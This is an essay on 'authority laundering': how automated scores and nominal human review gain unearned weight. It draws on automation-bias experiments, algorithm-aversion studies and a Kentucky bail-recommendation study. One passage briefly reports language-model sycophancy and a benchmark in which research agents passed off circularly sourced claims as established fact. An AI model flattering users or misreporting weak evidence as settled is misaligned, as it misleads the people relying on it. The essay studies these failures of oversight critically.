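# Authority laundering: how automated outputs gain unearned authority and what that does to human oversight

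## What it means for an automated output to lend authority

Authority laundering is a working term for treating a judgement as independent evidence, or as having considered approval, because it has passed through an automated system or a nominal human check. It can arise wherever people act on computer-generated scores, matches or advice, including in courts, police stations, hospitals and banks, and lately in conversations with chatbots. Psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have studied parts of it, mostly under other names.

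In an invented case, a benefits officer suspects that a claimant is hiding income. She enters the suspicion in the case system, which combines her entry with the claimant's payment history and returns a fraud score of 82 out of 100. Her supervisor, who has forty files to clear that day, sees the score and approves an investigation. The file now contains a suspicion, a score and an approval, and a later reader could easily take these for three separate grounds, even though only the officer has looked at the claimant.

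Nobody here has lied. The supervisor may believe she relied on a measurement, and the officer may take the score as proof that she was right.

### Neighbouring terms

"Authority laundering" has no settled definition, and several published terms overlap with it. The most carefully defined is agency laundering, which the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham set out in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). On their account, a person launders her agency when she is morally responsible for some matter, gives another process, person or body a part in causing the outcome, credits it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability, obscures her own part by doing so, and as a result fails to account properly for what happened.

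Rubel and colleagues give an example that involves no computer. A department chair wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it herself. Instead, she appoints a committee whose members she knows will abolish it, and when her colleagues complain, she replies that it was the committee's decision. Rubel and colleagues would not call this laundering if she had appointed the committee out of a commitment to democratic governance, even if the result had been just as predictable, because she would then have only the appointment to explain.

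Agency laundering is a way of escaping a demand for reasons, whereas authority laundering, as used here, concerns how much weight other people give to an output. It can occur even when nobody is avoiding such a demand. The benefits officer might openly admit her suspicion, and other people would still give the 82 more weight than they should.

Mathwashing is closer to this. During the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, Rycroft-Smith and Macey (2020) used the word in *Handwashing and mathwashing* to mean making an argument more credible by appealing to mathematical authority. Rubel and colleagues also discuss "bias laundering" and "masking". The first term follows Maciej Ceglowski's 2016 remark that machine learning is "like money laundering for bias". Barocas and Selbst use the second for hiding intentional discrimination behind an information system.

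### Whose authority, and who borrows it

A machine can lend authority to a human choice through perceived objectivity, the belief that an output is neutral or accurate because a machine produced it. O'Neil (2025), a mathematician who worked in finance, calls an algorithm "an opinion embedded in math" because somebody has to choose the past data and the definition of success used to build it.

The Houston school district defined a good teacher by pupils' test results. As Rubel and colleagues recount, it bought a proprietary program that purported to isolate each teacher's contribution to those results, and in the first three years it removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers whom the program rated ineffective. Teachers could not audit their scores, and the district refused to correct mistaken ones, saying that it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everybody and that this might change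 all the other teachers' reports. The American Statistical Association had pointed out that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores. The district had decided to treat the scores as a measure of teaching, but dismissed teachers received that decision as a finding.

Authority can also pass from a person to a machine's output. The American newspaper chain McClatchy wanted its reporters' bylines on AI-generated articles, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Cylon Problem and Informational Power*. One executive said that human bylines would show "authority" to Google and so raise the articles in its search results. Another said that unless journalists had a contractual right to withdraw their byline, "we're going to use their name". A person's signature on an official decision can lend authority in the same way. Human-washing means using nominal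 human review to make an automated decision look legitimate. Experiments on it are best discussed alongside the laws that require a human reviewer.

McClatchy and the department chair knew what they were doing, but many of the interesting cases are unintentional. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes "confidence laundering", in which weak evidence passes for rigorous analysis because an AI system has presented it in the format and vocabulary of one. The analyst typically believes the method is sound. Haber (2026) describes the reverse, in which AI fabrications pass undetected into professionals' work, and notes that American liability rules presume intentional misconduct. Such rules will apply more readily to conduct like McClatchy's than to the supervisor with forty files.

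### Automation bias

The main psychological explanation for that supervisor's behavior is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A related effect is anchoring, in which the first number or answer a person sees pulls their later estimate toward it, so even someone who honestly checks the evidence herself can settle on a figure too close to the 82.

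It also matters whether the output is a prediction or a recommendation. A prediction gives the likelihood of an outcome ("this claim is probably fraudulent"), while a recommendation gives a course of action ("investigate") and so contains a value judgement about which mistakes are worth risking.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the founding experiments, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the wider project, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short trials on a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. There were 100 such events. Half the students worked from the instruments alone. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and told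 them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. One student followed none of them and nine followed all six.

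Over all 100 events in the 1999 experiment, students with the automated aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid helped a good deal on the 88 events it handled properly. The paper's abstract reports that the students without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the silent events. The experiment does not show that people are better off without the machine.

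The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka attributed part of the effect to people's liking for shortcuts. The article adds that people make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and that they tend to conform to authority figures, which computers can resemble.

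Aviation Today also describes professional pilots in a more realistic simulator than the students' joystick setup. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

Alberdi et al. warn that calling all of this over-reliance presumes a cause, when several mechanisms can produce the same error and training does not address all of them. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the habit of discounting a system's advice, often after seeing it fail once, even where it outperforms human judgement. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats both habits as badly calibrated trust. The same person may show both, depending on her prior, meaning what she believed before she saw the output and how strongly.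 Selective adherence is following automated advice more readily when it fits that prior or a stereotype.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that was readily available. In the strong form, she considers the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The paper regards the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, which means treating the system's judgement as better than one's own because of its source.

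For the weak form, they cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect decision support raised commission errors by 65.8% compared with no support, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. For the strong form, they cite a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues. Players first judged from a partner's record how likely that partner was to cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

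Button presses alone cannot distinguish the two forms, so the 1999 results do not show whether the students ignored the gauges or read them and deferred. The supervisor in the invented case might fall outside both forms, because Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if a competent person in that role could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort, and they exclude errors forced by an unreasonable workload.

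An anonymous reviewer of Jovchevski and colleagues' paper objected that the strong form may just be good sense, since a person unsure of her own estimate arguably ought to defer to a system with a good record. They reply that trust is well calibrated when reliance matches what the system can do, regardless of the user's confidence. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy. The scoring system returns "high risk". She knows that its data underrepresent gig workers, but she defers because the system is usually accurate.

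The loan officer does look biased, but she has a specific reason to doubt this score. The reply is weaker when a reviewer has no such reason. Someone who always follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten will be wrong one time in ten, and those errors do not show that the policy was foolish. We can call a case strong automation bias only if we know what the reviewer had grounds to believe, as well as how the case turned out. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on a task they cannot verify.

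### When a second opinion counts

Evidence is independent when its errors do not depend on errors in the evidence we already have. If two witnesses who have never met give the same description of a car, both can be wrong only if each made the same mistake separately. If one of them got the description from the other, a single mistake is enough to make both wrong, so the second statement adds almost nothing, however sincere the witness is.

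In the benefits case, the officer's suspicion influenced the score and the score influenced the approval, so one mistake could affect all three. The score of 82 may still have some value, since the payment history could contain real information. But the part that came from the officer's own entry should not count as further evidence for her suspicion, and the supervisor can't tell how large that part is. With a chatbot, the problem can be worse because of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a view the user has stated or implied.

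A second person may not provide an independent check. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people flying alone with 48 two-person crews. Neither the second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error. Training helped only when it described the errors themselves. It cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omissions unchanged. A plausible reason the second person didn't help is that both people relied on the same aid, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve.

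Courts also use the word "independent", but more loosely. A Wisconsin judge had a score from the risk tool COMPAS before him when he sentenced Eric Loomis. The state supreme court upheld the sentence because the score was "supported by other independent factors". Rubel and colleagues approve of the ruling because it keeps the judge responsible for the sentence. But the score and the judge's other reasons may not have been independent evidence. Those reasons included Loomis's conduct and history, and COMPAS also draws on criminal records, so the two may have shared a source.

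Software that gathers evidence can make the same mistake. *LaunderBench* (2026) tested language models working as research agents on claims with weak or circular sourcing. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two older models among the worst performers, reported such claims as established fact 90% and 78% of the time. The test checks the models' answers for certain types of justification, including agreement among several sources, which circular sourcing imitates.

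### The arithmetic of review

Human oversight means that a person can examine, correct or reject a system's output before or after it takes effect. An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the output. Review improves accuracy only if overrides correct more errors than they introduce.

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs and 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, which removes 5 errors, but she also overrides 6% of the 90 right ones, which adds 5.4. Her review makes the results slightly worse, raising the total from 10 errors to 10.4.

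In general, let N be the number of outputs, e the share that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right, and s the share of right outputs that she spoils. Then:

errors after review = N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s]

Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × s, where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right outputs she spoils. With e at 10%, c must be more than nine times s. The more accurate the system is, the harder this condition is to meet. If the reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs, she must spoil fewer than about 21% of the right ones when the system is wrong 30% of the time, 5.6% when it is wrong 10% of the time, and 1% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

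A reviewer who signs everything has c and s both at zero, so the number of errors doesn't change, but every output now has a human approval attached. The reviewer's independence affects c. If she tends to go wrong on the same cases as the system, or reads only what the system shows her, she will catch few of its mistakes however careful she is.

The invented figures are close to real ones. On Skitka's averages, the aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. The students responded correctly to about 5.6 of those (47%) and made errors on about 5.0 of the 88 that the aid handled correctly (5.6%). They made about 11.3 errors in total, compared with 12 for someone who always followed the aid.

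The reasoning so far treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely right. If wrongly accusing a claimant is worse than missing a fraud, each error has to be weighted by the harm it does, and a reviewer who raises the total number of errors may still be worth having if the ones she prevents are the more harmful ones.

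## Experiments on why people accept or reject a machine's advice

A reviewer may accept a wrong score because a machine produced it or because it agrees with what she already thought. The two look the same from the outside, but they call for different remedies. Telling her how often the system fails might help in the first case, but it will probably do little in the second, since she would have accepted the same score from a colleague.

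Experimenters can separate the effect of a machine label from the effect of advice fitting what people already believe. They can present the same advice labeled as coming from a human or a machine and see whether people respond differently, or keep the label fixed and vary whether the advice matches people's beliefs.

### The same advice under two labels

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Zurich, mostly students at the technical university ETH, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each student, made up of nine details such as family background and favourite subject. Before each block of five profiles, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The experimenters told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles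 on average, and picked human estimates within two percentiles of the model's, so participants got nearly the same number from either source.

For 108 of the participants, the estimate they chose became their answer, and they chose the model's 66% of the time. The other 184 could change the estimate before submitting it, which raised the preference for the model by 7 percentage points.

The label mattered much less once the estimate was on the screen. Participants who could make changes did so in 63% of cases, and they changed the model's estimates as often as the human ones. When they changed an estimate, they moved the model's by about 10.5 percentiles and the human's by about 11.4. That difference is statistically significant, but it is less than one percentile in a task where the final answers were off by about 18. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary for lawyers on Oxford Law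 Blogs, Sele and Chugunova wrote that participants were less likely to adjust algorithmic recommendations. The paper supports only the claim that their adjustments to those recommendations were smaller.

The changes also made the answers slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against 17.4 for people who couldn't intervene. Participants were a little less likely to change the worst estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, than the better ones (60% against 64%). Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an emergency brake. They did here, but deference to machines doesn't explain it, because the same thing happened with the human estimates. Participants had only the profile that the model had used, so if a student's profile looked weak but she scored brilliantly, both would underestimate her.

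Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked Japanese adults to imagine being jurors in a murder trial and to choose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). All participants read that a veteran judge and an AI trained on case law had considered the case and disagreed. Half read that the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and the other half read the reverse.

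The facts of the crime also varied. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with him and his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, who either had terminal cancer and wanted to die or was pressing him to leave the house. Watamura and colleagues expected jurors to side with the judge when the case called for sympathy.

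Who had recommended what had almost no effect on the sentences in either experiment. The experiments had 1,735 and 1,731 participants, but about half of them failed a check on whether they had read the story, which left 787 and 860 for the main analysis. Without the mitigating circumstances, the average sentence rose from 3.43 to 5.20 in the first experiment and from 3.64 to 5.98 in the second. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in sentences that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.14 and 0.25 for the circumstances, and 0.00 both times for who had recommended what.

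This result fits equal deference to the judge and the AI, which is how Watamura and colleagues read it, but it fits just as well with jurors who ignored both. The two advisers always disagreed, so equal influence from each would have cancelled out, and no group decided without advice. The experiments are evidence against a strong preference for either adviser, but they don't show how much authority either one had.

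*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, the participant received advice from either "an AI" or "a human analyst", described as extensively tested or still being tested, and could then change the answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right.

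The label made little difference to either group. The public switched answers 12.1% of the time after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice, and the cadets 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant. (A descriptive table in the same paper puts the overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves.) The note about testing did affect the cadets, who switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

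Kahn and colleagues then analyzed the easier trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice far more often, the public in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. These percentages are shares of all such trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice when they received it. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated by regression, was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

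Kahn and colleagues count every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, though they concede that some participants may just have been confident in their first answer. Confidence seems to me the likelier explanation, because participants changed their answers about as rarely when the advice came from a human analyst.

They are also cautious, rightly, about attributing the gap between the cadets and the public to the cadets' training. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, when guessing would give about 50%. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but the regression can't adjust for the three years between the survey of the public in 2022 and that of the cadets in 2025.

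Students and cadets do not yet sign off on real decisions, but *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law. When they forecast whether someone would reoffend, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. In decisions about warrants, they relied more on a face recognition algorithm than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. In sentencing, they gave the algorithm's advice as much weight as a judge's, but less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's.

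The same people expressed scepticism about algorithms when asked directly, so what professionals say about trusting machines is a poor guide to how they use the advice. The comparisons vary in how much they prove, because an algorithm needs little authority to outweigh an anonymous informant but more to outweigh an experienced judge.

The trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues is still the strongest evidence, among the label experiments covered so far, that the word "AI" can itself persuade people. Only the AI label had a significant effect in that game. In the other experiments, the label mostly had little or no effect on what people did with advice.

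### When people prefer the machine and when they avoid it

Much of the interest in algorithm aversion goes back to experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. Sele and Chugunova recount a less famous result from those experiments, which is that people who had received no feedback on the algorithm's performance were indifferent or preferred the algorithm.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019. They found that people follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person, and called this algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over a human adviser. Sele and Chugunova suspect that their own figures were lower because the algorithm in the 2019 experiment was almost perfect.

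These results can be reconciled, because the Zurich participants knew that the model was imperfect but never saw it get a particular student wrong. Many officials are in the same position. The benefits supervisor who approves an investigation may never learn whether the score of 82 was warranted, and she is unlikely to hear about claimants whom the score wrongly cleared. If aversion depends on seeing errors, officials who get little feedback will develop little aversion.

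In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly, which fits the 7-point rise in Zurich. Those participants also felt more confident in their answers (48 out of 100, against 41), although their answers were slightly less accurate.

Researchers have proposed many other conditions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists subjective or emotional tasks, high-risk decisions and systems that users can't understand as sources of aversion. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field, which is hard to reconcile with what Kennedy and colleagues found among legal professionals. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, while having to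 answer to other people reduces it.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis that pools results from more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, tries to reduce all this to two conditions. Jackson Lu, a co-author, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human. According to MIT Sloan, forecasting a product's sales and estimating when an artist made a painting meet both conditions.

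Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were, on average, mildly averse to AI. Their responses to it were about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable (Cohen's d = −0.21). Responses varied with the field and even with the name the researchers gave the system.

Neither average is much help in understanding oversight, because liking a machine's advice is different from relying on it. A patient may prefer a human doctor and a shopper a human salesperson, while the official who processes their claims follows a computer's advice all day. The professionals in the survey by Kennedy and colleagues disliked algorithms but used them anyway.

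Rejecting a machine's correct advice can do as much damage as accepting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. An official who worries only about automation bias could train people to make the same mistake.

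### Advice that fits what people already believe

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested both explanations in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about schoolteachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance, and they also saw evidence that contradicted the prediction. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result. It also varied the ethnic background of the teacher with the low prediction. Participants were more likely to follow a low prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. This pattern did not differ significantly between advice from the algorithm and advice from the expert.

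The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again showed no sign of automation bias, but this time there was no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm contributed to discrimination against families. They suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to this kind of bias.

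That may be right, but they arrived at the explanation after seeing the result, and they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. The civil servants may have differed from the public all along, or guessed what the experiment was about. The effect in the second experiment may also have been partly luck. So selective adherence appeared in one of the two experiments that looked for it, and did not appear among the civil servants, whose decisions matter most.

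The finding on automation bias held all three times, but it is narrower than the term suggests. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice. Skitka and colleagues' flight-simulator study compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. If officials follow a wrong algorithm and a wrong expert equally often, the Dutch design would show no automation bias, even though the wrong advice may be doing a lot of harm.

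Police officers have shown a similar pattern. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch street-level officers up to three fictional incidents each: a burglary, an ATM robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to help close off the area. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two positions. The recommendation either matched the officers' professional intuition or contradicted it, and only some recommendations came with an explanation.

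Across 294 decisions, the officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own judgement. Explanations made no difference to their trust. Selten and colleagues argue that officers may therefore correct a faulty system's mistakes, but that even a fair system will have trouble correcting an officer's bias.

This isn't necessarily a bias. An officer who takes up a position she would have chosen anyway may not have been influenced by the machine. Her prior beliefs can also be good evidence. If years of patrolling have taught her that burglars leave by the canal, she has some reason to doubt a system that sends her to the motorway. The teacher experiment is more troubling because ethnicity gave participants no good reason to believe a prediction that the other evidence contradicted. Such people are hard to supervise because experience and stereotype both feel like professional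 judgement to the person relying on them.

### Overrides that follow the reviewer's prior

Blind deference is at least easy to notice, because a reviewer who follows every output has an override rate of zero. A selective reviewer is harder to spot. She does override, sometimes often, and her corrections may even be good, but which outputs she corrects depends on what she already believed.

In a hypothetical example, a teacher-rating system wrongly marks ten people as poor performers in each of two equally large groups. The reviewer has other evidence that would expose all twenty mistakes. She thinks well of one group, so a low score there surprises her, and she checks the evidence and corrects six of the ten mistakes. In the other group, a low score looks about right to her, and she corrects two. The example assumes she never makes a correct score wrong.

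| | Wrong scores before review | Corrected | Wrong scores after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group she thinks well of | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Group she thinks badly of | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Both groups | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Her review removes eight of the twenty mistakes, but it leaves one group with twice as many wrongly marked teachers as the other. The system had treated the two groups alike, so if she had signed everything without reading it, there would have been more mistakes but no disparity.

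The usual checks on a reviewer would probably miss this, because her override rate looks healthy. An auditor who planted a few wrong scores to test her attention might well pass her, unless some of those scores happened to fit what she already believed. To find the problem, the auditor has to compare her corrections across groups, using cases of similar strength in each. Researchers have made similar comparisons, by race, of bail judges' actual overrides in Kentucky.

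Selective adherence also gives the reviewer a respectable reason for whatever she decides. She can cite the score as support when it matches her judgment and otherwise say she used her professional discretion, as the rules require. She can be sincere each time. But over a hundred files, she never changes her mind because of the score and still cites it whenever it matches her view. This is authority laundering without any deference to the machine, so telling her to trust the machine less would not stop it.

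### What an invented case leaves out

Nearly all of these experiments use vignettes, short invented cases that people judge in a single sitting. This lets researchers hold the advice constant and change one word, but it also removes most of a normal working day, such as the queue of files, the manager who asks about an override, and the claimant who phones to complain. About half of Watamura's participants couldn't answer three simple questions about the story they had just read, and one would hope for closer attention from a juror. Zehnle and colleagues even say that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

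Experimenters also choose whether participants see the advice before or after making their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues had participants commit to an answer before the advice appeared, and people tend to stand by an answer they have given. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with AI support that came either before or after their own judgement. Wrong support affected the judgements, particularly when it came first. In many offices the score is already on the screen when the official opens the file, so the low rates of following wrong advice in the aircraft task may understate how often officials follow it.

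Kahn and colleagues point out that the aircraft task couldn't measure omission errors, because participants could correct an answer only after advice had arrived. In the vignettes about jurors, teachers and escape routes, participants are also given advice and asked to judge it. A caseworker's more common mistake may be failing to open a file because the system didn't flag it.

The aircraft advice was also right or wrong at random, and an office would soon get rid of a system that bad. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Kennedy and colleagues similarly note that trust in autopilots and factory robots builds up over long use and can turn into overtrust. A survey with ten or twenty questions can't reproduce how several hundred correct scores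 in a row affect the person checking the next one.

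## Bail judges in Kentucky and the protection a recommendation gives

The people in those experiments had little to lose from a wrong answer. A judge who releases a defendant before trial can end up in the newspaper if the case goes badly, and in some places she has to win elections. That gives her a reason to follow a recommendation whether or not she believes it, because she can later say that she did what it advised. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky's bail law to look for this motive in about 131,000 real cases.

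### What a bail judge decides

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides on what terms the defendant can leave jail before trial. She can release him without asking for money, or she can set money bail, a sum he has to post before he gets out. She is supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring him back to court and keep the public safe, but defendants who can't raise the money stay in jail without a conviction. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) recounts a 2018 case in which a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay and spent the next 83 days in jail.

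If a judge releases a man who then commits a crime, everybody can see her mistake, but if she jails a man who would have come back to court and harmed nobody, there is no way to find out.

In Kentucky, judges usually make bail decisions over the phone. Within 24 hours of the booking, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, describes the defendant and the incident to the judge, who decides in a few minutes. The defendant isn't on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges.

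Between March 2011 and June 2013, the officers calculated a risk score by answering twelve yes-or-no questions and adding up the points. A pending case added 7 points, an earlier conviction for felony escape added 3, and the lack of a verified local address added 2. Most other answers were worth 1 or 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and the judge heard only the level. A man with a pending case (7), no verified address (2), an earlier misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, so the officer described him as moderate risk. If his new charge was a serious felony, it added one more point and made him high risk.

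A law that took effect on June 8, 2011, did not change this calculation but added a recommendation that judges not set money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" was enough.

The recommendation contained a large policy choice, because the score only ranked defendants by risk and could have been used with a different cut-off. About 90% of cases were classed as low or moderate risk, yet judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched judges' existing practice. The legislature chose 14 because the state's jails and prisons had been filling up.

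### Better information or less blame

Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, and the recommendation followed from it automatically. If recommendations affected judges only by improving their predictions, as the usual explanation holds, the law should have had no effect.

Albright's other explanation is that a recommendation makes a visible mistake cheaper. In her model, p is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or get arrested again, and M is the blame the judge expects if he does. The chance that he can't post money bail and stays in jail is q, and D is what it costs the judge to have jailed him. She sets money bail when

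p × M > q × D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is 10, D is 2 and q is 50%. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, M drops to 5 and her threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct now goes home without paying, even though the judge's estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

The model assumes that judges care only about their reputations, which is surely too cynical a view of any real judge, but it gives two predictions that we can tell apart using the data. Under the first explanation, nothing should change in June 2011, while under the second, judges should become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants and treat high-risk ones as before.

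### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright first compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk cases with the change for high-risk cases over the same months. This design, called differences-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all defendants alike. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the low- and moderate-risk group, from 31%, with no similar rise in the high-risk group. The same law required police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

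Her second design uses only cases near the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is nearly the same risk as one with 14, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation only for the first. At 14 points, the judge also hears "high" instead of "moderate", and more of the defendants have felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap in release without money bail between 13 and 14 points in each period and subtracted the earlier gap from the later one. The gap was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it, which leaves 6.2 for the recommendation. Judges granted release without money bail to only 16% of defendants with 14 points, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of roughly 40%.

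Before the law, officers and judges could skip the risk level, but afterwards they had to discuss it. If many judges had never heard the level before, the law gave them a prediction and a recommendation together, and the estimate would combine the effects of both.

To find out how common this was, Albright looked at the other cut-off, between 5 and 6 points. Defendants on both sides of it got the same recommendation, so a difference between them reflects almost entirely the labels "low" and "moderate".

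| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

*Gaps are in percentage points of defendants released without money bail.*

If every judge had used the levels all along, the gap at the lower cut-off should have been as large before the law as after it. It was 7.9 points before and 9.9 after, so Albright infers that judges had used the levels in about 80% of the earlier cases. She calculates that the other 20% of cases, where the label was new, account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points at the upper cut-off. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, which is her main result of 30 to 40% more lenient decisions in marginal cases.

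The range understates the uncertainty. It reflects uncertainty about how strongly the word "high" affects a judge, but not chance variation in the underlying gaps, and the gaps from before the law are based on less than three months of cases. The 80% figure also assumes that judges consulted the levels equally often at both cut-offs.

Albright therefore adds a check that doesn't depend on the 80% figure. About 7% of the cases were misdemeanors in which the defendant scored zero, with no convictions, no missed court dates and no pending case. A judge could tell from the call that such a person was low risk, so the label "low" gave her no new information, even if she had never heard a risk level before. Yet release without money bail rose in these cases too, from 66% by about 15 percentage points. Judges had previously been asking for money in a third of them. They can hardly have thought these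 defendants dangerous, but releasing even a harmless-looking defendant can end up embarrassing a judge.

### What the study infers about blame

These results are strong evidence against the recommendation having worked by informing judges. They are weaker evidence that it worked by protecting them from blame, because Albright's model includes only those two explanations and there are several others. Judges may have followed the recommendation because a legislature had passed it and they respect legislation. They may also have followed it to avoid the small trouble of giving a reason, or because they took it as a sign of what their colleagues would now do.

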